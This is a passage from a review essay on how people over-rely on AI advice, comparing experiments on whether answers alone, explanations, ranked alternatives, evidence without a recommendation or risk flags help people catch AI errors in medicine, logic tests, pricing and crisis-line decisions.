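| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

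People with AI answered more questions and got fewer right, so they must have missed some that they would have got right alone. When money was at stake in Study 3, the percentages imply that people with AI lost an average of about 36 cents over the six questions, compared with about 3 cents for people without it.

Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that money would make people decline more often, and that AI would weaken this effect. The second prediction failed in all three experiments. Where money raised the rate of declining, the increase was a few points with or without AI, and it was statistically clear for both groups only in Study 3. Money had a more consistent effect on how people used the AI. With money at stake, they asked for advice on 4.53 of the six questions in Study 3, down from 5.27, and Study 2 showed a similar drop. People with AI also got more answers right when money was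 at stake in all three experiments. In Studies 3 and 4, the researchers reminded people of the stakes before every question, but those with AI still declined far less often than those without it.

Only Study 2 measured confidence. Without AI or money, people's average confidence was 29.6 on a scale of 0 to 100, close to the 28% they got right. With AI, confidence rose to 75.9 while accuracy fell to 10%. Adding money barely changed this, with confidence at 73.5 and accuracy at 17%. Comparing averages is a crude test of calibration, but gaps of more than 55 points are too large for the method to explain.

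The accuracy results need more caution because the scoring accepted vague answers. For the vehicle question, "a car" counted as correct, although the full answer was a 2008 blue Toyota Aygo. People who copied the AI's "Fiat 500" got no credit. Part of the accuracy gap may therefore come from the AI's wrong answers being more specific than people's own guesses.

Marcoccia and colleagues also argue that participants who said "I don't know" less often can't have been delegating sensibly, because the AI was nearly always wrong. Relying on the AI did turn out badly, but the participants may still have reasoned sensibly. Nobody told them that the AI was bad at these questions, and a person whose chatbot usually gets film trivia right has some reason to believe it. When the researchers put the same questions to newer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in July 2026, those models were often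 right on every question except the one about the vehicle. The experiments show that people could not recognise the kind of question on which the AI fails. They don't show whether people would stop saying "I don't know" as readily with a reliable AI, or whether that would harm them.

### Why people follow wrong answers

One possible cause is anchoring, in which a person starts from the answer on the screen and doesn't move far enough away from it. Testing this requires comparing AI-first with human-first advice, which none of these experiments did. Marcoccia and colleagues came closest, finding that people declined at nearly the same rate whether they had asked for the AI's answer or it simply appeared. Advice can therefore affect people who didn't ask for it, but that would be true under most explanations.

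Following an answer also saves effort. If people follow answers mainly for this reason, rewarding accuracy should make them check more, and in both sets of experiments it made them rely on wrong advice less. But effort can't be the whole explanation. Even with money and feedback, Shaw and Nave's participants followed 58% of the wrong answers they saw, although larger rewards might have reduced this further. Time pressure makes thinking harder, yet it did not lead people to open the chatbot more often. And someone who has never seen a film can't work out the colour of a cartoon turtle in it by thinking harder. Effort may matter more when checking is possible but slow. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify.

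People may also mistake fluent writing for competence. Marcoccia and colleagues favour this explanation, and if it's right, language models would be more misleading than older software. None of these experiments tested it properly by giving the same wrong answer in both confident and hesitant wording. Fluent writing can't be necessary for the effect, because Dratsch's radiologists saw only a suggested category and still went wrong. Sánchez cites an experiment in which identical wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether the researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert.

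Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. A simpler account fits their results equally well. When a right answer gains 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10, answering pays on average if the chance of being right is above 50%. People with AI and money at stake were 73.5% confident on average, so by their own estimate they were usually right to answer. The AI had raised their confidence past the threshold, so the threshold itself need not have moved. To separate the two accounts, researchers would have to compare how often people with and without AI decline to answer at the same level of confidence.

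The difference affects which interface design would help. A person who is too confident needs to know how reliable the AI is on that type of question, while a person whose threshold has dropped might benefit more from a prominent "I don't know" option or from cognitive forcing. So far the experiments give little basis for choosing between these remedies.

### What happens with ordinary advice

Liu and colleagues describe a simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals in which incorrect AI support made participants less accurate than they were unaided, while correct support made them ten times as likely to decide correctly. The tenfold figure probably refers to odds, since a probability already above 10% can't increase tenfold.

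In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, a study of 185 medical students, accuracy improved for 65 after they used AI and got worse for 26. The weakest students gained most, though some of their improvement may have been a return to their usual level after a bad first attempt. Both the students who improved and those who got worse rated the AI as more influential than did the students whose accuracy stayed the same, so feeling influenced didn't show them whether the AI had helped.

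However, doctors don't always use good advice. Sánchez reviews a randomized trial by Goh and colleagues in which 50 physicians worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those using only conventional resources, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers planted no errors, yet the physicians with GPT-4 missed most of the possible benefit. The trial did not measure why, but if over-reliance were the only problem, their scores should have been much closer to the model's.

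Evidence from routine care is thinner. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial of a chatbot called PreA, tested whether doctors were copying its assessments into their clinical notes. A classifier was barely better than chance at identifying which notes came from consultations that used PreA, and diagnoses, test orders and treatment plans did not differ significantly. The paper's description of this as compelling evidence against direct copying is too strong, because the test detects systematic differences across many notes and could easily miss a doctor who occasionally accepts a wrong suggestion. The result does suggest that the near-wholesale copying seen in some experiments is not inevitable in practice.

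A more basic limitation is that none of these experiments compares a single answer with a fuller version of the same advice. Most compare right advice with wrong advice, or AI with no AI. They also differ in how much detail came with the answer. Dratsch's radiologists saw only a category, while Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave a short rationale with every answer, and people still followed four-fifths of its wrong ones. Because no group saw the chatbot's answer alone, it is unclear whether the rationale made people more likely to catch the errors or to accept them.

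## Do reasons and alternatives improve on the answer alone?

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared an AI's answer alone with two fuller forms of advice in an experiment with 101 US radiologists. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, for 2,020 assessments in total. Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed in a diagnosis instead of choosing from a list.

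One group worked without AI. The other groups saw advice from an early 2024 version of GPT-4, in one of three formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation (about 63 words on average)
- five possible diagnoses, ranked by likelihood, each with a short justification (about 209 words)
- a single diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning, a format that researchers call chain-of-thought (about 189 words)

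The researchers did not correct GPT-4's mistakes. The table shows how often GPT-4's diagnosis was right, how many percentage points the radiologists gained over the group without AI, and how often they gave the same diagnosis as it did. Each gain has a 95% confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

| Format | GPT-4 right | Gain over no AI | Followed right diagnosis | Followed wrong diagnosis |
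|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Some cells give a range because the rate varied with whether GPT-4's explanation was correct. For the ranked list, the accuracy rate and the rate of following refer to the first diagnosis. The list included the right diagnosis in 80% of cases.

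Only the group with step-by-step reasoning did clearly better than the group without AI. It also beat the single-diagnosis group by 7.2 points (0.3 to 14.2) and the ranked-list group by 9.7 points (3.2 to 16.3). Spitzer and colleagues conclude that visible reasoning helps physicians find and correct GPT-4's errors.

The last column of the table supports this only in comparison with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning contained errors (94%) than when it was sound (91%). Following a correct diagnosis did no harm, but radiologists who were using the reasoning to judge it should have hesitated more when the reasoning was faulty.

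The ranked list did worst, even though doctors learn to consider several diagnoses so that they don't settle on one too early. GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases. In three of them, the right diagnosis was second on the list, yet most radiologists gave the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete and so discourages doctors from thinking of other diagnoses. That could explain why they missed diagnoses outside the list, but not why they passed over the second one. The ranking may have mattered more, since it still indicates which answer to prefer, unlike designs that present evidence without recommending an answer.

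### How much of the gain came from better advice?

GPT-4 gave 16 right diagnoses with step-by-step reasoning and 15 in the single-diagnosis format, so the radiologists who saw the reasoning also had slightly better advice. This alone could have raised their scores. Radiologists shown a single diagnosis followed about 90% of right answers. When the answer was wrong, about 30% copied it, so at most about 70% could have reached the right diagnosis. Replacing one wrong answer with a right one would therefore add between 20 and 90 points on that case, or between 1 and 4.5 points to the average over 20 cases. The extra right diagnosis could account for anywhere from a small part to more than half of the 7.2-point advantage.

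Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct answer were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the single diagnosis. When they looked only at cases where the diagnosis and explanation were right in all three formats or wrong in all three, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage.

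The paper's scores for this second check are garbled, but they are most likely 77.6% without AI, 89.6% with a single diagnosis, 95.8% with the ranked list and 94.0% with step-by-step reasoning. These percentages fit a set of only eight cases. The scores with AI are so high that GPT-4 was probably right on all or nearly all of the cases, so the check could hardly show whether reasoning helps people catch mistakes. It does suggest that the format made little difference when GPT-4's advice was equally good in every format.

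Controlling for the radiologists' experience and skills also weakened the comparisons. The reported advantage was then 7.0 points (−0.9 to 14.9) over the single diagnosis and 3.9 points (−3.9 to 11.7) over the ranked list. However, the paper gives the 7.0-point figure for two different comparisons, so some of these results may be mislabelled.

The firmest result is that radiologists did better with step-by-step advice than with no AI, since this held up in the adjusted analyses. The ranked list's effect on wrong answers is also large, but it comes from a different set of mistakes, because GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases in that format and in four with step-by-step reasoning. The advantage of reasons over a single diagnosis is much less certain. If it is real, it seems to arise because GPT-4 was right more often and radiologists were more willing to follow its correct advice,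 with little sign that they were better at catching its errors. GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any group of radiologists, so on these cases accepting every answer would have worked better than judging the answers with the help of reasons.

### Two accounts of what explanations do

Many earlier experiments had also found that explanations improve decisions. But Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, pointed out that explanations could have raised scores in the experiments they reviewed just by making people agree with the AI more often. In those experiments, the AI alone was more accurate than people were, with or without its help. In one, people trying to identify fake hotel reviews were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% with the AI, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time.

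Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words in the review or a written argument for the logic question. On every task, people with AI help did better than people or the AI alone, but adding explanations to the answer and confidence did not significantly improve accuracy. Explanations often made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects nearly cancelled out.

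Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that such results depend on how much work an explanation saves. Someone who receives an answer can solve the problem herself, check the answer or accept it. An explanation makes checking more attractive only if it makes checking easier than solving the problem. An explanation for a reading comprehension question may take about as much effort to follow as the passage itself, so people have little reason to use it.

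In five studies, 731 people tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people followed wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced this over-reliance, and explanations that were easier to understand reduced it more. Higher pay for correct answers also made people rely less on wrong ones. In the last study, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to follow and on explanations for harder mazes.

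Mazes suit this theory unusually well because finding a way out can take a long search, but a person who sees a proposed route can trace it and notice where it runs into a wall. A bad explanation of a medical diagnosis often has no such obvious error. It may be quick to read and still take a specialist an hour to refute, so being easy to understand isn't enough unless the explanation also makes mistakes easy to see.

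### When reasons mainly increase agreement

Later experiments with language models often produced the pattern that Bansal and colleagues described. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 47 trained tutors and 48 online workers to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. Effective praise, by their standard, refers to the student's specific effort instead of just saying "good job". Each participant judged 20 examples without AI and 20 in each of four AI formats. The AI was right on 80% of the examples.

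The table combines the tutors and the online workers. The two error columns show how often participants made a wrong decision when the AI was wrong and when it was right. For the examples without AI, these columns are based on the answer the AI would have given.

| Format | Accuracy | Errors when AI wrong | Errors when AI right | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 71% | 53% | 24% | 7 |
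| Label only | 72% | 71% | 17% | 6 |
| Label and highlighted words | 73% | 72% | 15% | 12 |
| Label and written reasons | 74% | 77% | 14% | 11 |
| Label, highlights and reasons | 75% | 78% | 12% | 12 |

Written reasons made people significantly more likely to follow the AI, both when it was wrong and when it was right, while highlighting had no clear effect in either case. Neither kind of explanation significantly improved accuracy, and both nearly doubled the time people took. If people followed a weaker AI's advice at the same rates, adding written reasons to the label would make them less accurate whenever the AI was right on fewer than about two-thirds of examples.

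The tutors rejected more advice than the online workers did, whether it was right or wrong, and were less accurate overall (71% against 75%). Chen and colleagues describe this as a difference between experts and novices. But without AI, the tutors were no more accurate than the online workers, so they may not have been experts at this task.

In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 27 students tried to work out the missing panel in visual puzzles. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Next they saw an explanation and had another chance to change their answer. The explanation was either a written rationale or a heatmap of the parts of the image that had most influenced the AI.

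| Stage | Accuracy | Confidence (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer made the students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation that followed raised their confidence without improving their accuracy. The effect on accuracy did not clearly depend on whether the AI's answer was right. With only 27 students, the study could have missed a small benefit. The students had also revised their answers once before seeing any reasons, and they might have used an explanation differently if it had come with the AI's answer.

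Agreeing with an AI can be especially harmful when a person has information the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided whether to hire fictional candidates. For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI had the same ratings for education and experience. For the next 20, participants also had a rating for personality fit, which affected the correct decision more than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating. Participants made their own decision before they saw the AI's recommendation, and each correct decision earned them money.

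One group saw only the AI's recommendation, and two others also saw either short or long reasoning for it. When the personality rating was available, people who saw only the recommendation agreed with the AI on 77.3% of candidates, versus 81.3% with the short reasoning and 81.7% with the long. Having that rating improved accuracy by 18.2 points for people who saw only the recommendation, 16.2 for those who saw the short reasoning and 15.0 for those who saw the long.

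The researchers conclude that seeing the reasoning led participants to give less weight to what only they knew. The higher agreement supports this, but the smaller gains are harder to interpret. Visible reasoning had modestly improved accuracy in the first half, when nobody had the personality rating, so part of the difference in gains may come from a higher starting point. The reasoning also didn't make participants ignore the rating, since people in every group used it and made much better decisions with it.

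The reasons in this experiment did not include the information participants most needed. A sound argument about a candidate's education and experience could still lead to the wrong decision if her personality rating was low. Checking the argument would not reveal this problem, so participants had to treat the argument as incomplete and add the missing fact themselves.

### When reasons helped people catch mistakes

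Cohen and colleagues also ran two experiments in which separate groups saw different kinds of help. In both, the AI was right on six of ten questions. On visual puzzles, people without AI got 24.6% right, and the groups with AI got between 53.5% and 60.5%. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probability for each option made no significant difference.

The results for LSAT logic questions were very different. Twenty people saw only the AI's answer. Other groups of twenty saw the answer with an explanation by ChatGPT-5, an explanation by a human expert, or the AI's probabilities. "Recovery" in the table means a person answered correctly when the AI was wrong.

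| Help with logic questions | Accuracy | Followed right answers | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| With AI's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |
| With expert's explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| With probabilities | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |

People who saw the AI's explanations followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. They were also more accurate than the AI alone, which scored 60%. If they had simply trusted the AI more in general, they would have followed more right answers but corrected fewer wrong ones. This is the best evidence in these studies that reasons can help people both accept an AI's right answers and reject its wrong ones.

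Cohen and colleagues suggest that explanations helped here but not with the puzzles because people can compare a written argument directly with a written question, while a puzzle requires them to turn words back into shapes. That would fit the theory about how much effort checking takes. But the two experiments used different AI models, explanations and participants, so they can't isolate the cause. Bansal and colleagues found no such benefit on LSAT questions, and Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations from that earlier work. The AI-written explanations may have been better, or may have given people useful facts about the other options even when they supported the wrong one.

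The logic result also needs repeating with more people. Each group had only 20 students and saw the same four AI mistakes, so one mistake that was unusually easy to spot could have changed the recovery rate a lot. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy and recovery, which suggests one of them was copied by mistake.

Providing the source material can also make checking easier. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims to assess, such as a claim that a windmill can never generate as much energy as it took to build. Participants saw the AI's verdict and its level of certainty, and could open two documents on the same screen. One group also saw reasons for the verdict, another saw reasons for the AI's level of certainty, and a third saw neither. All participants then chose whether to use the AI's verdict or do more research.

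Participants used the AI's verdict 73% of the time when it was right and 36% of the time when it was wrong. The kind of explanation did not significantly affect these choices. When asked what they had used to decide, participants named the documents most often. The explanations did change how participants checked. Of those without written reasons, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the groups with reasons.

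The gap between 73% and 36% suggests that people could distinguish good verdicts from bad ones fairly well. In earlier studies that linked to outside websites, relatively few people opened the sources. Putting the documents on the same screen may have made them easier to use, but every participant had them, so the experiment can't show how much they helped. Choosing "do more research" was also easier than finding the correct answer, and someone who always chose it would never have accepted a wrong verdict.

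Fewer people opened all the documents when they had written reasons, but they were not significantly more likely to accept wrong verdicts, so the drop may not reflect automation bias. The reasons for the windmill verdict quoted the documents, including a statement that a well-placed turbine could generate as much energy within three years as it took to build. Someone who had read that quotation may have had less need to open the source. Skipping the source saves time if the quotation is accurate and fair, but the reader can confirm that only by checking the source.

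### Does a second answer help?

Offering two answers might make people less likely to settle on the first one. Bansal and colleagues tested this in a pilot by highlighting evidence in beer reviews for both a positive and a negative reading. People were less likely to follow wrong predictions than when they saw evidence only for the AI's prediction, but they performed worse overall. The researchers then showed both sides only when the AI was unsure, which also did not significantly improve accuracy over other explanations.

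In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) used 191 harder questions, on which the model GPT-5-mini had relatively low confidence. The questions covered subjects such as science, long documents and deception. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the questions reserved for the final analysis, their accuracy rose from 28.4% without help to 38.3% with it, about the same as the model's own 37.7%.

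People gained 17.4 points on questions the model got right and 5.3 points on questions it got wrong, though the second gain was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues conclude that people mainly adopted good suggestions and did not become reliably better at overriding bad ones. But because the model was wrong on most of these questions, the smaller gain still accounts for about a third of the total improvement. People may have benefited modestly even when the model was wrong, and there was no sign of the loss that wrong single answers caused in other experiments.

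Xu and colleagues' experiment shows that two explained answers can help people on questions that are difficult for the model. It doesn't show that the second answer was responsible, because no group saw only the model's first answer. The radiology experiment suggests that naming an alternative may do little on its own, since most radiologists ignored the right diagnosis when it was second on the list. An alternative needs to come with a way to tell when it fits the case better.

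### Reasons a person can check

Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, in *Unveiling the hidden layer*, tried to separate how much explanations help people from how much trust they create. They asked 200 people to judge whether each of 12 cars was worth more than $15,000. After a first judgement, participants saw the AI's answer, which was right half the time. About half of the participants also saw which features of the car had most influenced that answer. In a final questionnaire, participants rated how clear the AI's reasoning was, how competent it seemed and how responsible it was for the decisions.

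People who found the reasoning clearer made fewer switches from a right answer to a wrong one when the analysis held constant how competent and responsible they thought the AI was. But they also tended to see the AI as more competent and more responsible, and people who saw it that way made more of these switches. Overall, greater clarity was associated with more switches from right to wrong.

These ratings can't show what caused the switches. The researchers randomized only whether people saw an explanation, and this correlated only weakly with wrong switches (0.105), well within what chance could produce. People also rated the AI after all the tasks, so those who had often taken its advice may have rated it as competent for that reason. The two opposing effects are plausible, but the experiment doesn't show that explanations produced them.

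The explanations in this study described the model. A chart may correctly show that a car's mileage raised the AI's estimate, but the buyer still can't tell whether mileage deserved so much weight. Other reasons describe the case itself. If an AI tells a doctor that a shadow on a lung has grown by 4 mm since March, she can open the March scan and measure it. Being told that the shadow has "features consistent with cancer" gives her nothing new to look at, and the description would also fit many harmless shadows.

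A reason is more useful for checking an answer if it looks different when the answer is wrong. Suppose an AI gives a doctor 100 answers about scans, 80 right and 20 wrong, and she accepts those whose reasons seem sound. If the reasons are fluent but vague, she accepts 76 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. About 81% of the answers she accepts are then right, hardly better than the 80% she would get by accepting everything. If she can compare the reasons with the scan, she accepts the same number of right answers but only 8 wrong ones, so about 90% of those she accepts are right. Of the 16 she rejects, 12 are wrong, so the rejected answers are worth a second look.

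People could rate both kinds of reasons equally clear and helpful, so a designer would need to show people reasons for right and wrong answers and measure how often they accept each answer. The results may differ between users, because a radiologist can check a reason by measuring a shadow on an old scan, while a patient given the same reason usually has to trust it.

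## Is it better to give evidence and withhold the recommendation?

Giving reasons for a recommendation often makes people more likely to agree with it, whether it is right or wrong. *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) therefore proposes dropping the recommendation. In this design, called evaluative AI, the person picks a possible answer and the system shows the evidence for and against it. She can then do the same for other answers before she decides.

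In Miller's example, a system narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three likely ones without recommending any of them. If a doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the system shows that the lesion's colour, scarring and position on the back support the diagnosis, and that its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against the diagnosis.

Most systems that explain their recommendations give evidence for the recommended option and against the others. This is little help to a doctor who suspects that one of the others is right. Miller argues that it encourages fixation, in which people look for support for one hypothesis and neglect the rest. He also thinks it fits badly with how experts work, since they tend to use intuition to find a few likely options and then look for evidence about each.

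Some of his support comes from Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind did little better. The best decisions came from trainees who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people evidence against the answer they favour, but a weaker reason to hide the recommendation, because a system could recommend an answer and list the evidence against it.

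Miller limits his proposal to decisions that have medium or high stakes, come up rarely and leave time to explore. He expects it to take more effort than a recommendation does, and he accepts that people may ignore the evidence just as they often ignore explanations.

### Weight of evidence

A system that presents evidence for each option needs a way to measure how strong that evidence is. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, used a quantity called weight of evidence. For a feature x and a hypothesis h, it is:

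weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

P(x | h) is the chance of seeing the feature if the hypothesis is true, and P(x | not h) is the chance of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. A positive weight supports the hypothesis, and a negative weight counts against it. If the features are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, you can add their weights.

Suppose a system sorts houses into low, medium and high prices, with a third of houses in each group. Before anyone looks at a particular house, the probability that its price is high is 1/3, or odds of 0.5. The house is well built, which is four times as likely for high-priced houses as for the others. It is also old, which is only 0.4 times as likely for high-priced houses. The weights are the natural logarithms of these ratios, +1.39 for construction and −0.92 for age. Their sum of +0.47 multiplies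 the odds by 1.6, from 0.5 to 0.8, so the probability of a high price becomes 0.8/1.8, or 44%.

If the other two price groups split the remaining 56% equally, each has a probability of 28%. "High" is then the system's top answer, but it is more likely to be wrong than right, and someone shown only the label "high" can't tell.

Adding "44%" to the label would also reveal the doubt, without withholding anything. But evidence has the advantage of showing where the doubt comes from. If a buyer knows that the old house was completely rebuilt last year, she can disregard its age. The odds then rise to 2 to 1 and the probability to 67%.

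### An experiment with house prices

Le and colleagues tested this kind of evidence on 302 people recruited online. Each person saw six features of each of 12 houses and divided 100 points among the three price categories according to how likely each seemed. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence for it. Another saw the same evidence without the prediction. The last group saw the evidence for and against all three price categories, with no prediction.

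The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them. They scored people's estimates with the Brier score, where lower is better. It is the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the true outcome, counted as 1 or 0.

| | Prediction with evidence | Evidence for hidden prediction | Evidence for every option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
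| Matched a wrong prediction | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Departed from a right prediction | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Time for the whole task | 17.9 min | 18.6 min | 18.1 min |

People who saw evidence for every option had significantly better Brier scores than either of the other groups, and they took no longer. Their answers were much less likely to match a wrong prediction than those of people who saw the prediction, but were also more likely to differ from a correct one.

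Showing people the evidence for a prediction while hiding the prediction itself worked badly. In a second experiment, 95 other people explained their choices in writing. Those who saw only the evidence often ignored it and judged the house by its features, apparently because they couldn't tell which price the evidence was meant to support.

The advantage of showing every option depends on how often the model is wrong. Compared with showing the prediction, it reduced agreement with the model by 6.6 percentage points when the model was right and by 20.6 points when the model was wrong. Even if people gave the right answer every time they avoided agreeing with a wrong prediction, showing the prediction would lead to more right answers once the model was right on more than about 76% of houses. If they gave the right answer only half of those times, the threshold would be about 61%. The model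 in this experiment was wrong half the time, which makes the benefit of withholding its prediction unusually large.

The evidence could also mislead people. For one house, all the evidence about "medium" was favourable and there was strong evidence against "high". Everyone who saw evidence about every option chose "medium", but the right answer was "high". Hiding the prediction made little difference here because the evidence came from the same mistaken model and supported the same answer.

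### An experiment that found no improvement

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income. Participants saw 20 facts about each individual, such as age and education, and were paid more for better estimates. The model was right about 15 of the 20 individuals in the pool.

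In the version closest to Miller's proposal, participants could click one button for evidence that the income was above the median and another for evidence that it was below. Other groups saw the evidence immediately, a recommendation, both or neither.

| Group | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation only | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence only | 0.185 | 56 |
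| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

The differences in Brier score could have been due to chance. The three groups with evidence took significantly longer than people with no AI or with only a recommendation. Of the 91 people who could request evidence, 57 opened both sides every time.

Kornowicz points out that Le and colleagues displayed their evidence by default. Having to click for evidence may have reduced its use in his study, but this can't fully explain the different results, because one of his groups saw all the evidence immediately and still did not clearly outperform the unaided group.

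The form of the recommendation may matter more. Le and colleagues' model gave a label, such as "high", while Kornowicz's gave a probability. His participants could see from the number alone when the model was unsure, so they had less to learn from the evidence. His task also had only two possible answers, so evidence against one was evidence for the other. Le and colleagues' task had three possible house prices, so people who saw the evidence for a single prediction learned much less about how the other two compared. Kornowicz's model was also right more often, so people had less to gain from resisting its recommendations.

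Kornowicz's experiment was also less sensitive to small effects. Each participant made only four estimates, and he chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized difference. The improvement in Le and colleagues' Brier scores was small, so he could have missed a benefit of that size. Still, the group that requested evidence had the worst average score of the five, which doesn't suggest a missed benefit.

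### Does the recommendation itself change people's judgement?

The people who lost the prediction in Le and colleagues' study also gained evidence about the other options. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, separated these changes. Their 290 participants judged whether a given theme was present in sets of 16 words. One group had no AI. The others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Three of these groups saw its recommendation, either alone, with an explanation, or with a tool for exploring other interpretations. The fourth could explore the evidence but saw no recommendation.

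Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People without a recommendation took the longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision, compared with 28.9 seconds for those who saw only a recommendation.

Benk and Miller also used signal detection theory to measure separately how well a person distinguishes real themes from false ones and how much evidence she needs before she says yes, which is her threshold. All three groups that received a recommendation had lower thresholds than people without AI, including the group that could explore other interpretations. The group that received evidence but no recommendation did not differ significantly from people without AI.

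This supports Miller's claim that a recommendation affects judgement even when people can examine the alternatives. But the difference between giving and withholding a recommendation is uncertain. The estimated threshold fell by 0.19 with a recommendation alone and by 0.09 with evidence alone. Only the first drop was statistically clear, but comparing each group with unaided people does not establish that the two groups differed.

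A lower threshold can also help when a miss does more harm than a false alarm, because it leads people to miss fewer real themes, though they accept more false ones. Benk and Miller give the opposite example of a forensic analyst matching suspects, for whom a false match could be disastrous. Their results show that a recommendation can change which mistakes people make without changing their accuracy.

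### Saying what to do or what the system found

A system can also report its finding without turning it into an instruction. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (Adam, Balagopalan and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictional crisis line, each about a man in a mental health emergency. They could send medical help or call the police, and were told to call the police only if the man might become violent. The researchers randomly varied the man's race and whether the summary identified him as Muslim.

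Some participants had no AI, and the others got advice from one of two language models. The researchers had trained one model to suggest calling the police more often for African-American or Muslim men. The advice was either a prescription ("our model thinks you should call for police help") or a flag showing that the model had marked the call for risk of violence. The flag resembles an attention signal, which researchers have also tested in chess.

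Without AI, participants showed no clear bias. With recommendations from the biased model, clinicians' odds of calling the police were 1.54 times as high for African-American men as for white men, and 1.49 times as high for Muslim men as for men whose religion the summary did not mention. For non-experts, the odds were 1.55 and 1.72 times as high. When the biased model only flagged calls, none of these disparities appeared.

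The next table shows how strongly participants followed the models. Each figure is the odds of calling the police when the model suggested calling them or flagged the call, divided by the odds when it did not. A figure of 1 means the model had no influence.

| Advice | Clinicians | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Biased model, prescription | 2.82 | 3.82 |
| Unbiased model, prescription | 2.74 | 2.87 |
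| Biased model, flag | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Unbiased model, flag | 1.57 | 1.18 |

Adam and colleagues conclude that flags leave people room to correct a model's mistakes. A simpler explanation for the non-experts' results is that the flags had no clear influence on them, whichever model produced the flags. If they ignored the flags, good advice couldn't have helped them either. Clinicians followed the unbiased model's flags to some extent but not the biased model's, which may mean that they recognised better advice. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased model simply recommended calling the police too often for clinicians to find it reasonable.

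The two versions also differed in more than wording. When a model's output favored medical help, the prescriptive version displayed that recommendation, while the other version showed no flag. Part of the difference in influence could come from leaving out half of the messages. The experiment also measured bias but not whether each call to the police was justified, so it can't show which form led to better decisions overall.

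### Newer tests with doctors

Two recent experiments with doctors give little support to withholding recommendations. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 clinicians to decide under time pressure whether injured children needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The clinicians listened to spoken accounts of 12 simulated cases with no AI, with a display that summarised the findings as they came in, or with the same display plus a recommendation at the end. A quarter of the recommendations were wrong.

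With the summary alone, the odds of a correct decision were 1.26 times those without AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With both the summary and the recommendation, the odds were 1.80 times those without AI, a statistically significant difference. The two AI formats did not differ significantly from each other.

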